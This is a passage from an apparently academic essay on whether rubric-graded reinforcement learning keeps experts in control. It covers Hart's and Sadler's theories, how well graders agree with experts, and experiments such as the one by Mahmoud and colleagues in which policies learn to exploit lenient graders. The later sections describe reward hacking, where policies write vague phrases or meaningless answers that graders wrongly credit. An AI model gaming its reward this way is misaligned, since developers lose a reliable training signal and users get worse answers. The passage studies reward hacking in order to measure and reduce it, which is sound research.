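Several papers have already applied Hart to AI. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) uses his distinction between a settled core and a disputed fringe. It also stresses his other tool, precedent, in which past rulings on a phrase accumulate until they mark out what it can mean. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares language models to judges and discusses *Constitutional AI* at length. *Closing the Loop* (2026) comes nearest to training rewards. It separates legal questions that a program can check, such as deadlines and tax computations, from questions that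 call for discretion, and suggests that even the latter have checkable parts. For instance, an answer that weighs constitutional rights against each other should discuss every right affected, a requirement very close to a rubric criterion.

These works deal with general principles or with law. None of them applies Hart's scorer to a grader with a rubric for one prompt, and the comparison is imperfect. A judge gives reasons that later courts can follow or reject, whereas a grader's verdict on one answer doesn't bind its verdict on the next.

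In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) turned 56 principles from the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude into rules and had five open models judge whether replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85 per cent. On the five most disputed rules, telling all the models to follow the same legal method of interpretation usually reduced the disagreement but did not end it. The results show that competent models can read the same vague sentence differently, but the percentages don't carry over to rubrics, because a criterion written for one prompt is normally far more definite than these rules.

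### Why Sadler distrusted lists of criteria

Hart's doubts concern how a single rule is applied. The education researcher Sadler argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) that a list of criteria can fail as a whole even if a marker applies every item correctly. He wrote about essays, projects and other student work with no single right answer, and drew on conversations with university teachers.

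The teachers described work that seemed brilliant overall but did not excel on every criterion, and work that did well on every criterion but was mediocre. Many of them trusted their overall impression and quietly adjusted the separate marks until the total matched it. Sometimes a marker could name the missing criterion that explained the difference, but she couldn't use it openly because the university had promised students that only the published criteria would count.

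Sadler offers several explanations. Published lists for written work usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but he had collected more than 50 from such lists, and his collection was still incomplete. Criteria that look separate when written down overlap when a marker applies them to an essay. Some qualities cannot be described, because people learn to recognise them only through experience. Adding up points also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, which a good judge might not allow.

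He calls the result indeterminacy and distinguishes it from ambiguity. More information can resolve an ambiguous criterion, as when the poetry rubric's author explained what she meant by alliteration. Indeterminacy comes from adding up a fixed list of criteria, so it remains even when every criterion is clear. Testing each criterion of a reward rubric against the grader can therefore remove doubts about wording, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between criteria or fill gaps in the list.

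Sadler relies on teachers' accounts and doesn't count how often a rubric's total conflicts with a teacher's overall impression. He assumes for the sake of argument that each piece of work has a "true" grade, which is hard to accept where experts disagree. He also concedes that overall impressions have well-documented faults: markers are harsher on a middling essay after a run of good ones, drift towards leniency or severity, and let their knowledge of the student affect the mark. A rubric for a single prompt should do somewhat better than a general list, because its author chose the criteria with that question in mind. But Sadler's teachers could notice when a total looked wrong, and a grader that checks one criterion at a time can't, because it never forms an overall impression.

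### Delegates who apply vague standards

People also apply standards that somebody else wrote. At an examination board, a senior examiner writes a marking scheme, and junior examiners use it on thousands of scripts. Hart describes legislatures that require an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work, and leave an administrative body to decide what that means. We don't normally say the legislature has lost control of the law by doing this. It isn't obvious why a language model shouldn't settle doubtful cases if a junior examiner may.

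The junior examiner's choices are acceptable partly because she shares a background with the person who wrote the scheme. According to *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), markers rely on heuristics that they build up through repeated marking, such as which misconceptions are common, how much evidence is enough and how much credit a partly right answer usually gets. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) notes that instructors often add private criteria to the rubric that students see. So the written rubric was never meant to be complete. A language model has been trained on a great deal of medical writing and may also share much of the physician's background. The reply succeeds to the extent that the model does share it, which has to be tested by experiment.

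The parallel is weaker when it comes to correcting decisions. A junior examiner who is unsure how to mark a script can ask the senior examiner, and a student can ask for a second marking. Buyl and colleagues note that courts develop the law slowly, case by case, with time for review, whereas an AI developer can reproduce one questionable choice across millions of interactions at once. Whether an expert should delegate hard cases to a grader therefore depends on what she can still correct after handing over the rubric.

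### Author, arbiter, auditor

Developers like to say that an expert is "in the loop", a phrase that can describe three quite different jobs.

An author writes the criteria before training, so she can settle a hard case only if she foresees it. She cannot respond when the policy writes the sentence about ibuprofen.

An arbiter decides doubtful grades during training. She can rule on the telephone helpline, for example, and her ruling could go into the grader's instructions as a precedent for similar answers. This is probably the job most people imagine an arbiter doing, and it is the most expensive. One pass over the medical prompts of Gunjal and colleagues involves 2.2 to 6.4 million verdicts. If the grader referred 1 per cent of them to a physician who spent a minute on each, she would need about 370 to 1,070 hours. The grader would also have to recognise which verdicts are doubtful, because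 it would not refer an answer such as "it would be good to have him looked at" if it confidently accepted it.

After training, an auditor reads a sample of the policy's answers. She can judge them as a whole, with or without the rubric, so she could notice the ibuprofen. By then the policy has learned to recommend it, and the developer has to revise the rubric and train again. Her sample may also miss a rare fault. If the bad advice appears in one answer in 200, a sample of 100 answers will miss it about 61 per cent of the time.

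One person can do more than one of these jobs. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, which the grader applied to every query in training. Before training, the team audited the grader by comparing its scores with the experts' own labels. Training then used about 632,000 rewrites, eight for each of about 79,000 questions, and no expert arbitrated among them.

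### The two arguments

The argument that rubric rewards keep the expert in charge has four premises:

1. The criteria state what the expert looks for in an answer.
2. The grader reads the criteria as she would, so that its verdicts match hers.
3. The formula combines the verdicts as she would combine them.
4. The rubric covers the answers that the policy will write during training.

If all four premises are true, every reward is the grade the expert would have given, and it doesn't matter that she never sees the answers. Bansal and colleagues state this view most plainly, describing expert judgment as "captured once and replayed at scale". Their model retrieved the right documents up to 6 per cent more often than models trained on all-or-nothing rewards. This result supports finer-grained rewards, but it doesn't test whether the experts would have given the same 632,000 scores. Han and colleagues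 assume the first premise when they define a rubric as something that turns implicit intent into explicit criteria. Mehta and colleagues, who sell expert rubrics, chose human authors because they think rubrics written by models tend to miss what users mean but don't say.

The opposing argument needs only three:

1. The text of a rubric leaves some cases open.
2. In an open case the grader must still return a verdict, so the outcome depends on the grader and no longer on the expert.
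3. Training moves the policy's answers towards those cases.

The grader therefore decides a growing share of the rewards as training goes on, although the rubric hasn't changed. Buyl and colleagues accept the first two premises for general principles. They found that models trained on human choices develop their own ways of weighing principles, which in their view "challenges the purpose of having any principles at all". *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also concludes that rubric rewards can fail, but attributes the failure to the formula, because grouping the same criteria differently, without rewording them, recovered part of the lost quality. This is an objection to the third premise of the argument for expert control, and it would hold even if the rubric had no open wording.

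The opposing argument would lose most of its force without its third premise. Hart's rules work "over the great mass of ordinary cases", and a grader that chose freely in one case out of a hundred would do limited harm if the proportion stayed there. Both sides accept that it may not stay there. Mehta and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning efficiently finds and exploits errors in the reward, and they regard their testing of each criterion against the grader as a defence. They and the sceptics disagree about whether such testing can be enough. The rubric's author does it before training begins, and the answers that would test a criterion hardest don't exist until the policy has written them.

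## Whether the grader reads a criterion as its author meant it

The argument for expert control assumes that the grader's verdicts match the expert's. Researchers can test this before training by having experts and the grader judge the same answers against the criteria, then comparing their verdicts. This test does not cover the answers that a policy learns to write during training, but a grader that misjudges ordinary answers is unlikely to do better on those.

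### Counting agreement

A grader gives false credit when it marks a criterion "met" and the expert marks it "not met", and a false refusal is the reverse. Suppose a physician judges 100 pairs of an answer and a criterion, and marks the criterion met in 80 of them. The table compares three invented graders with the physician.

| | Always returns "met" | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 80 | 76 | 64 |
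| Both say "not met" | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| False credits | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| False refusals | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for "met" | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

All three agree with her on 80 pairs, although the first would return the same verdicts on blank pages. Raw agreement flatters it because most of the criteria are met, and the 20 cases where the physician found something missing hardly affect the figure. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test, gives this as its reason for using macro-F1, which scores each verdict separately and averages the two. For "met", the score is

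F1 = 2 × (both say "met") / (2 × (both say "met") + false credits + false refusals)

and for "not met" the number of pairs that both call "not met" takes the place of the first count. The correction works in the other direction too. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), "met" was the rarer verdict, so a grader that refused everything would have looked good on raw agreement.

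Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance. It takes their observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each marks a criterion "met", and divides the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

None of these measures accounts for the criteria's weights. A false credit for "urges emergency assessment today" counts the same as one for "uses plain words", although the first criterion is worth 10 points and the second 2.

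### The test of HealthBench's grader

OpenAI compared the verdicts of HealthBench's grader, its own model GPT-4.1, with those of physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the same physicians' verdicts to find out where physicians differ. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one answer to one prompt, judged on one criterion. In 94.1 per cent of the cases exactly two physicians gave a verdict, and no case had more than five.

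The test cases involve only 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many prompts. Physicians wrote nearly all of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for one prompt each, so the test left those out.

GPT-4.1's grades had a macro-F1 of 0.709 when compared with physicians' grades. Physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation, so the grader did about as well as another physician would. Physicians marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would have scored about 0.44.

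Physicians disagreed more often on some themes than on others. They gave conflicting verdicts on 30.0 per cent of the cases about asking the user for missing context, 25.8 per cent of those about emergency referrals, and 19.2 per cent of those about expressing uncertainty. The rates for the other four themes fall between 19.2 and 30.0 per cent. The case of the man with the head injury would belong under emergency referrals.

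*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, later reported slightly less favourable results for graders on 52 conversations from OpenAI's validation data. Its graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 against one another. With so few conversations, the gap could be partly due to chance.

The 48,500 or so criteria that OpenAI's test left out may be easier to apply than the consensus criteria, because many of them are more concrete, like "names three warning signs". Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the consensus criteria by wording, and the models classed about 70 per cent as normative, meaning that they call for an evaluation and not just a check of facts or steps, though the three agreed only moderately on which ones. Physicians split slightly more often over normative wording. But criteria for single prompts may also be harder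 to apply. Each consensus criterion covers hundreds of cases, which gives its writers good reason to polish it, whereas a reviewer may read a criterion for one prompt only once, and applying it may require specialist knowledge. The score of 0.709 doesn't show which effect is larger, so HealthBench offers no direct evidence that the grader correctly reads the criteria that make up most of a rubric reward.

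### Criteria for single prompts

PRBench and ProfBench do supply such evidence, because experts wrote each of their rubrics for a single prompt. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models judge answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of PRBench's law and finance tasks, on every criterion. The experts agreed with each other at a macro-F1 of 0.813 and a kappa of 0.589. Against the two experts, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.802 and 0.605, and o4-mini averaged 0.801 and 0.603. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly below the agreement between the experts, at 0.765 and 0.535. The team chose o4-mini because it cost less to run.

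These scores are higher than HealthBench's, perhaps because criteria written for a single prompt are easier to apply, although the subjects, answers and experts also differ. Experts accepted 93.9 per cent of PRBench's criteria as sound, but a kappa of 0.589 shows that two professionals can accept a criterion and still disagree fairly often about whether an answer meets it.

ProfBench comes closest to testing whether a grader agrees with a rubric's author, because the expert who wrote each rubric also used it to grade reports from three models. Wang and colleagues compared more than 40 model graders with the experts on half of the 7,347 report-criterion pairs. The table shows seven of these graders. The three middle columns, one for each model that wrote reports, give the percentage of criteria the grader called met minus the percentage the experts called met, in percentage points.

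| Grader | Macro-F1 | o3's reports | DeepSeek R1's reports | Grok 4's reports | Cost of grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.792 | +3.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 | $41.46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mixed effort | 0.787 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | $0.70 |
| o3, high effort | 0.779 | +2.0 | +0.5 | +0.8 | $21.04 |
| Grok 4 | 0.777 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 | $58.70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.770 | +11.5 | +6.1 | +9.4 | $4.54 |
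| DeepSeek R1 | 0.722 | −11.6 | −9.3 | −8.8 | $3.05 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.679 | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | $0.56 |

The second grader is an open model that Wang and colleagues set to reason at length about physics, chemistry and style, and briefly about everything else. It nearly matched the best commercial grader for less than 2 per cent of the price, a saving that matters most when training needs millions of verdicts. But some cheap graders are much worse than others. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared graders with a panel of three strong models, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92 per cent of criteria, and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 76 to 83 per cent.

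Two other professionals in the same field also graded 1,127 of ProfBench's pairs. Agreement among the experts reached 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. For a yes-or-no question, this means any two experts gave the same verdict on at least 95 per cent of the pairs, on average. The professionals therefore seem to have read the criteria almost exactly as the author did, while the best model fell well short. A grader's errors in HealthBench can be due to criteria that physicians can't agree on either, but most of the errors in ProfBench must be the grader's own, because the text was clear enough for a colleague.

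ProfBench's experts agreed much more than PRBench's did, and the reason isn't clear. Repeated rounds of review may explain part of the difference. Many of ProfBench's criteria also state a number or a named fact, which leaves little to interpret.

Agreement varied with the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.873 in physics and 0.826 in consulting, but 0.719 in finance and 0.702 in chemistry, and most other strong graders showed the same pattern. Chemistry is also the subject whose criteria Tkachenko and colleagues found too vague and inconsistent to use. A low score can therefore come from a poor rubric, which changing the grader wouldn't fix.

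### Favouring one's own family

Wang and colleagues measured the bias in the three middle columns because language models tend to score their own answers, or those of related models, too highly. Their bias index is the largest of the three figures minus the smallest. They subtract it from macro-F1 to rank the graders, so they rate the open model level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also found that OpenAI's graders usually favoured o3's reports more when they reasoned for longer, and suggest this may be self-preference.

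The paper's table gives that explanation only weak support. Of the three models that both wrote and graded reports, o3 was most generous to itself, by about one point. Grok 4 was most generous to DeepSeek R1, and DeepSeek R1 graded every model harshly, but Grok 4 least harshly. Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta, favoured o3 far more than o3 favoured itself. Something about o3's reports, perhaps their style or layout, may lead many graders to score them higher, regardless of which company built the grader.

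This bias can change the ranking when models from different companies are compared. In GRPO training, all the answers in a group come from one policy, so giving each of them the same undeserved bonus doesn't change any advantage. The bias does harm if the bonus depends on a style that only some of the answers have, because the policy then learns that style.

A small average bias can also hide many wrong verdicts. With the mixed-effort grader, each model's overall ProfBench score came within 0.7 to 1.3 points of the score from human verdicts, because false credits and false refusals largely cancelled out. That is accurate enough for ranking models. But in training, the reward for an answer depends on only the 20 or so verdicts on that answer, which may all be wrong in the same direction.

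### Getting steadier verdicts

Trivial changes to the instructions can affect the grader. Wang and colleagues asked it whether an answer satisfied a criterion and allowed only "Yes" or "No". Switching to "True" and "False" lowered the result by 2.2 per cent, and switching to 1 and 0 lowered it by 4.5 per cent. Telling the model that it was an expert at grading, or to examine the answer from every angle, did not improve the result and cost more.

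Tkachenko and colleagues, whose grader also sees only the answer and one criterion, ask for each verdict three times to even out chance variation. They report high agreement between this grader and experts who applied the same rubrics to the same answers. But repetition only helps with errors that vary between runs. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 three times, its macro-F1 differed by no more than 0.2 per cent. This suggests that most of its mistakes repeat from run to run, and that a grader that takes "it would be good to have him looked at" for urging will probably do so every time.

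The most complete set of remedies is in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a free software package for grading with rubrics. By default, it sends the grader each criterion in a separate request, so that a good impression on one doesn't affect the verdict on the next. It can also send the same criterion to several different models and take a vote, and it can show the grader a few correctly graded answers, balanced between "met" and "not met" so that the grader doesn't learn to expect one of them. The grader must give a short reason for every verdict, and it may answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The developer then decides whether to skip that criterion, give it no points, give it part of the points, or mark it as failed.

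When the software can't read the grader's output, *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, counts the criterion as not met. The paper describes this rule as conservative, which is true for criteria that describe merits. For criteria that describe faults and carry negative weights, the rule is lenient, because the answer avoids the penalty without a verdict on whether it has the fault.

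Rao and Callison-Burch tested the examples on students' chemistry answers that human graders had marked. Adding five marked examples raised the grader's accuracy from 78.0 to 80.7 per cent over 819 verdicts, with 54 verdicts improving and 32 getting worse. An older, much smaller language model that other researchers had trained on graded answers from the same course reached 86.8 per cent. A developer with enough expert verdicts might therefore do better to train a grader on them than to show a grader a handful.

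Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, applied researchers' rubrics with 931 criteria to reports from three AI research tools. They agreed on 78.5 per cent of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They ranked the tools in the same order but differed in strictness. Claude judged that OpenAI's reports covered 62 per cent of the weighted criteria, while Gemini's figure was 77 per cent. *ClinConsensus* reports a similar difference: GPT-5.1 returned fewer "met" verdicts for each of 11 models than a grader aligned with physicians' verdicts.

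No combination of remedies worked best for every grading model that Rao and Callison-Burch tried, so developers have to check their own grader on their own criteria. A panel vote can't correct a misreading that all the panel's members share.

### When the experts disagree

In the HealthBench data, two physicians judging the same answer against the same criterion reached opposite verdicts in 22.5 per cent of cases. A grader's errors are hard to identify in these cases, because either verdict, "met" or "not met", matches one of the physicians.

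The usual measures therefore measure almost nothing about how a grader handles cases on which physicians disagree. Suppose two physicians judge every case and disagree on 22.5 per cent. A grader that is right on every unanimous case then agrees with them, on average, 77.5 + 11.25 = 88.75 per cent of the time, whether it settles the other cases by medical reasoning, by always taking the lenient side or by tossing a coin. Macro-F1 varies a little with the method but doesn't show whether the method is good.

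Matching physicians as well as they match each other is also a looser standard than it sounds. Two physicians who split on 22.5 per cent of cases agree on 77.5 per cent. On a split case, a grader always agrees with one of the two, so these cases add 11.25 points to its average agreement with them however it grades. It then needs to be right on only 85.5 per cent of the unanimous cases to reach 77.5 per cent. A grader could therefore match the physicians' rate of agreement while contradicting both of them on about one in seven of the cases they agree about, which in Hart's terms are plain mistakes and not choices.

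The reasons physicians disagree are only partly clear. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explain only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, so few physicians are consistently strict or lenient. Differences between criteria explain another 15.8 per cent. The remaining 81.8 per cent reflects how a particular physician judges a particular answer against a particular criterion, plus chance.

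In a separate group process, physicians had sorted many of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians split on 28.0 per cent of the cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked information, but on only 13.4 per cent where the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2 per cent for prompts with no uncertainty. This is possibly because they were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not what they would do themselves, so a dispute like the one over the man who hit his head four days ago needn't affect their verdicts. Agreement on verdicts is therefore not evidence that the profession agrees with the rubric.

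Developers can fix missing information by rewriting prompts or adding context, but the uncertainty it causes explains only about 3 per cent of the disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently. Nobody can say how much, because no physician in the data judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read slides with borderline abnormal cells agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. If a physician would have judged the phone helpline differently on another day, the grader has no fixed reading to match.

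An arbiter also needs some way to spot the doubtful cases. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to use features such as the length and wording of the text to predict which cases physicians would split on. Their predictions ranked a random split case above a random unanimous one 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. A method based on the meaning of the whole text scored 48.5 per cent. A split vote among several model graders might be a better warning sign, but they may not split on the same cases as physicians.

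### The author and the average expert

A grader that matched experts perfectly might still not read a criterion as its author meant it. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, the correct verdict on each criterion was the majority verdict of three senior physicians, none of whom had helped to write the rubrics. The developers accepted the grader if its score was no lower than the bottom quarter of the physicians' own scores, or if the margin of error around its score included their average. This is a sensible test of whether the grader reads criteria as a senior physician would, but it doesn't check the grader's reading against the author's.

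Suppose the author of the head-injury rubric wanted the man to have a scan, but two of three colleagues would accept a call to a medical helpline as "emergency assessment". The majority verdict is then "met", so a grader that follows her intent and returns "not met" counts as wrong.

When a criterion's author and most of her colleagues read it differently, there is a good case for using the majority's reading. The author's intention isn't in the text, and PRBench requires criteria that most readers can apply in the same way. If most of her colleagues misread the criterion, she should reword it. A developer might also prefer the view of most emergency physicians to that of the one who wrote the criterion. But the reward would then reflect the judgment of the profession, or of the members on the panel, and the claim that it keeps the author in charge would have to be revised.

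Experts disagree enough to affect training. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians judged 911 identically worded criteria and agreed on 75.6 per cent (a kappa of 0.512), so a grader can't match both of them on the rest. Their scores for whole answers differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where an answer with every merit and no fault gets 1. If one of them had given answer A the strict grader's score of 0.85, the other might typically give it 0.62 or 1. In a group of answers whose average score is 0.7, the policy would learn to avoid answer A if it got 0.62 and to repeat it if it got 1.

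### Agreement on the difficult criteria

A grader's overall agreement with the expert doesn't show whether it is guessing on the hard criteria. Suppose a rubric has 17 criteria that any reader can apply and three that need judgment. A grader that gets the 17 right and guesses on the other three will agree with the expert on 92.5 per cent of verdicts on average. A grader that spreads the same number of errors evenly over all 20 will have the same score but do far better on those three.

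Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.813 on criteria about finding information, 0.774 on those about reasoning and 0.768 on those about style. But a reasoning criterion may be trivial to check, such as one that specifies the sum of five numbers, and the style score rests on only about a hundred pairs. Rao and Callison-Burch grouped criteria by keyword and found that their two graders disagreed on 27.9 per cent of those about critical analysis, against 14 to 15 per cent of those about listing items or going into depth. This suggests that graders are less reliable where more judgment is needed, but it compares two models with each other and not with an expert.

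Borgohain and Mariathas point out that easy cases dominate HealthBench's overall score, and they suggest studying how graders perform on cases where physicians disagree. None of these studies compares a grader with experts separately on the difficult criteria. The central claim, that the grader applies expert judgment where a criterion is hard to apply, is therefore untested.

A direct test would have each author mark, before any grading, which of her criteria she expects to be difficult. She, several colleagues and the grader would then judge the same answers, and the researchers would report results separately for the criteria she marked and the rest. ProfBench already has the author's verdicts and those of two colleagues on 1,127 pairs. But their high rate of agreement implies that the three disagreed on fewer than a hundred of those pairs, and ProfBench's reviewers had probably removed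 the kind of criterion that such a test would need.

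## What training does to the grader's mistakes

A grader may agree with experts on nine verdicts out of ten, but that agreement is measured on answers collected beforehand. During training, the grader's verdicts shape the answers the policy writes next, and the policy learns from mistaken credit just as it does from deserved credit.

### How a rare error spreads

Suppose the policy samples 16 answers about the man with the head injury, and they differ only on the criterion "names three warning signs". One answer names three. Two name vomiting and confusion and add "or anything else that seems off", which the grader counts as a third sign. The other 13 name one sign or none, and the grader marks the criterion not met. The grader is right about 14 of the 16 answers, or 87.5 per cent, but two of the three answers it credited didn't meet the criterion.

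All three credited answers get the same advantage, so training makes all three more likely. It makes the 13 answers that were correctly denied credit less likely, but that doesn't show the policy how to name a third sign. If training continued until every answer earned the credit, and the vague phrase stayed twice as common as a real third sign, two answers in three would contain the phrase. The grader would then be wrong on 67 per cent of its verdicts while reading the criterion the same way as before.

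The first grading error that a policy learns to exploit depends on the policy as well as the grader. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems, using a language model to judge each answer against the known solution. Such judges sometimes accept meaningless answers, like a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of meaningless answer, the researchers multiplied how often the policy wrote it before training by how often the judge accepted it. In the 12 main runs in which the policy learned to cheat, it always began with the kind that had the highest product. It began with the kind that the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs.

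Lyu and colleagues had to use extra training to make the policy write these answers, because the original policy wrote them only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Rubrics lack this protection, because a policy often writes answers that nearly meet a criterion even before it is trained on the rubric.

In the maths experiments, the policy cheated only on hard problems, where it seldom earned the reward honestly. The advantage formula helps to explain this. If one answer in a group of eight gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its advantage is 2.65. If seven of the eight get the reward, each of those seven has an advantage of only 0.38. False credit therefore gives the largest advantage on criteria that the policy can't yet meet, and an expert may well have written such a criterion to test for a skill that models lack.

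### A weak grader and a strong one

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published an experiment that measured this effect with full rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models, so the experiment tests graders and provides little evidence about expert authors. In each subject, the team trained the policy twice, changing only the grader. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also judged the answers, but its judgments did not affect the reward.

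To choose the two graders, the team had several candidates judge the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority vote. The table gives the results as percentages of all verdicts.

| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False credits, medicine | False credits, science | False refusals, medicine | False refusals, science |
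|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

They took GPT-OSS-120B as the strong grader and GPT-4o-mini as the weak one. During training they stopped every 25 steps to examine the policy's answers to 300 test prompts in each subject. At each of these checkpoints they looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training grader marked met now but not met 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects, counted by weight:

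exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

Suppose that between two checkpoints the grader starts to credit the policy for three warning signs (5 points) and for the note about the drug (3 points), and all three panel models reject the credit for the warning signs. The exploitation rate is then 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. The rate counts only newly credited points, so it excludes what the policy could already do before training and measures what it is learning.

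With the weak grader, the rate in medicine rose from 39 per cent at the first checkpoint to 65 per cent at the end, and the rate in science rose from 63 to 75 per cent. With the strong grader, the rate showed no upward trend, staying between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science.

In medicine, only 10.3 per cent of the weak grader's verdicts on the untrained policy were false credits, yet 39 per cent of the first new credits were false. As in the invented group of 16 answers, when the policy meets few criteria, a modest number of false credits makes up a large share of all credits. The later rise probably has a similar cause. Once the policy has learned the criteria it can actually meet, more of the remaining credits can come only from a lenient reading.

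In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in about 250 steps and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak grader's own reward kept climbing. On HealthBench, an outside check, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200 and fell back to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper reports that it lost a quarter of its gain, but these scores make it about a fifth.) The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and kept almost all of that. Both policies ended with higher rubric scores than they started with, but model judges that compared the answers without seeing the rubric preferred the untrained policy in all four runs.

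### Three kinds of false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits, about seven times as many with the weak grader as with the strong one. For each false credit, GPT-5.4 read the grader's and the panel's explanations and wrote one sentence on why the grader was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted these sentences into three types, each with two kinds. The table matches them with the lenient grading of answer B. In that answer, the policy said that it "would be good to have him looked at" and named two warning signs.

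| Type | What the grader did | Share | In the head-injury case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part accepted for the whole (36.0%) | Accepted one of several required elements | 32.9% | Credits "urges emergency assessment today" though the answer sets no time |
| | Accepted too short a list | about 3% | Counts two warning signs as three |
| Unstated taken as stated (34.6%) | Inferred a claim from the context | 17.9% | Assumes that "looked at" means in an emergency department |
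| | Overlooked a missing reason or qualification | 16.6% | No match in answer B |
| Loose match (29.4%) | Accepted a related idea | about 8% | Takes "would be good" for urging |
| | Checked only the topic | 21.1% | Credits any sentence about seeing a doctor |

The miscounted list, the most obvious mistake in the invented case, was the rarest kind. The single verdict on "urges" could go wrong in four of the six ways, even though the criterion seems to ask for only one thing.

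Answer B's third lenient verdict doesn't fit the table, which covers only undeserved credit because all the weights in the rubrics behind it were positive. Here the grader failed to apply an 8-point penalty for saying that waiting is safe, because the answer had called watching him overnight "reasonable". The grader read the penalty too literally and the positive criteria too loosely, and both errors raised the answer's score.

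The shares hardly changed during training and hardly differed between subjects or graders. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses are general to grading with rubrics and that training produces more of the same mistakes. Some of these mistakes look avoidable. Every grader had instructions to mark a criterion met only if all its parts were met, and a third of the false credits broke that rule. Rubrics that follow PRBench's rule of one aspect per criterion would presumably give a grader fewer chances to make this mistake, but they would be longer.

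### How far to trust the panel

The panel consists of models, which may share the graders' misreadings. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. Rejections by all three models matched the experts' rejections with a macro-F1 of 0.805 in medicine and 0.803 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored almost the same, at 0.802 and 0.801. Some of the strong grader's "false" credits may therefore be ones that an expert would have granted, and its true figure could be lower than 15 to 28 per cent.

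GPT-4o-mini scored 0.763 and 0.745 against the same experts. The grader that scored four to six points lower on fixed answers gave about seven times as many false credits in training. A developer who saw only the fixed-answer scores could reasonably have picked the cheaper grader.

The team ran each setting only once, so chance may explain small differences. They repeated the medical run with the weak grader on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored the larger policies higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. All three policies are small compared with commercial models.

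Requiring a unanimous rejection also excludes cases where the panel split, and a split is likely when the text allows two readings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training pushes answers towards a grader's plain mistakes. It can't show whether training also pushes answers towards Hart's borderline cases, as the argument against expert control assumes, though a grader that leans the same way on every borderline case would reward such answers by the same mechanism.

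### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

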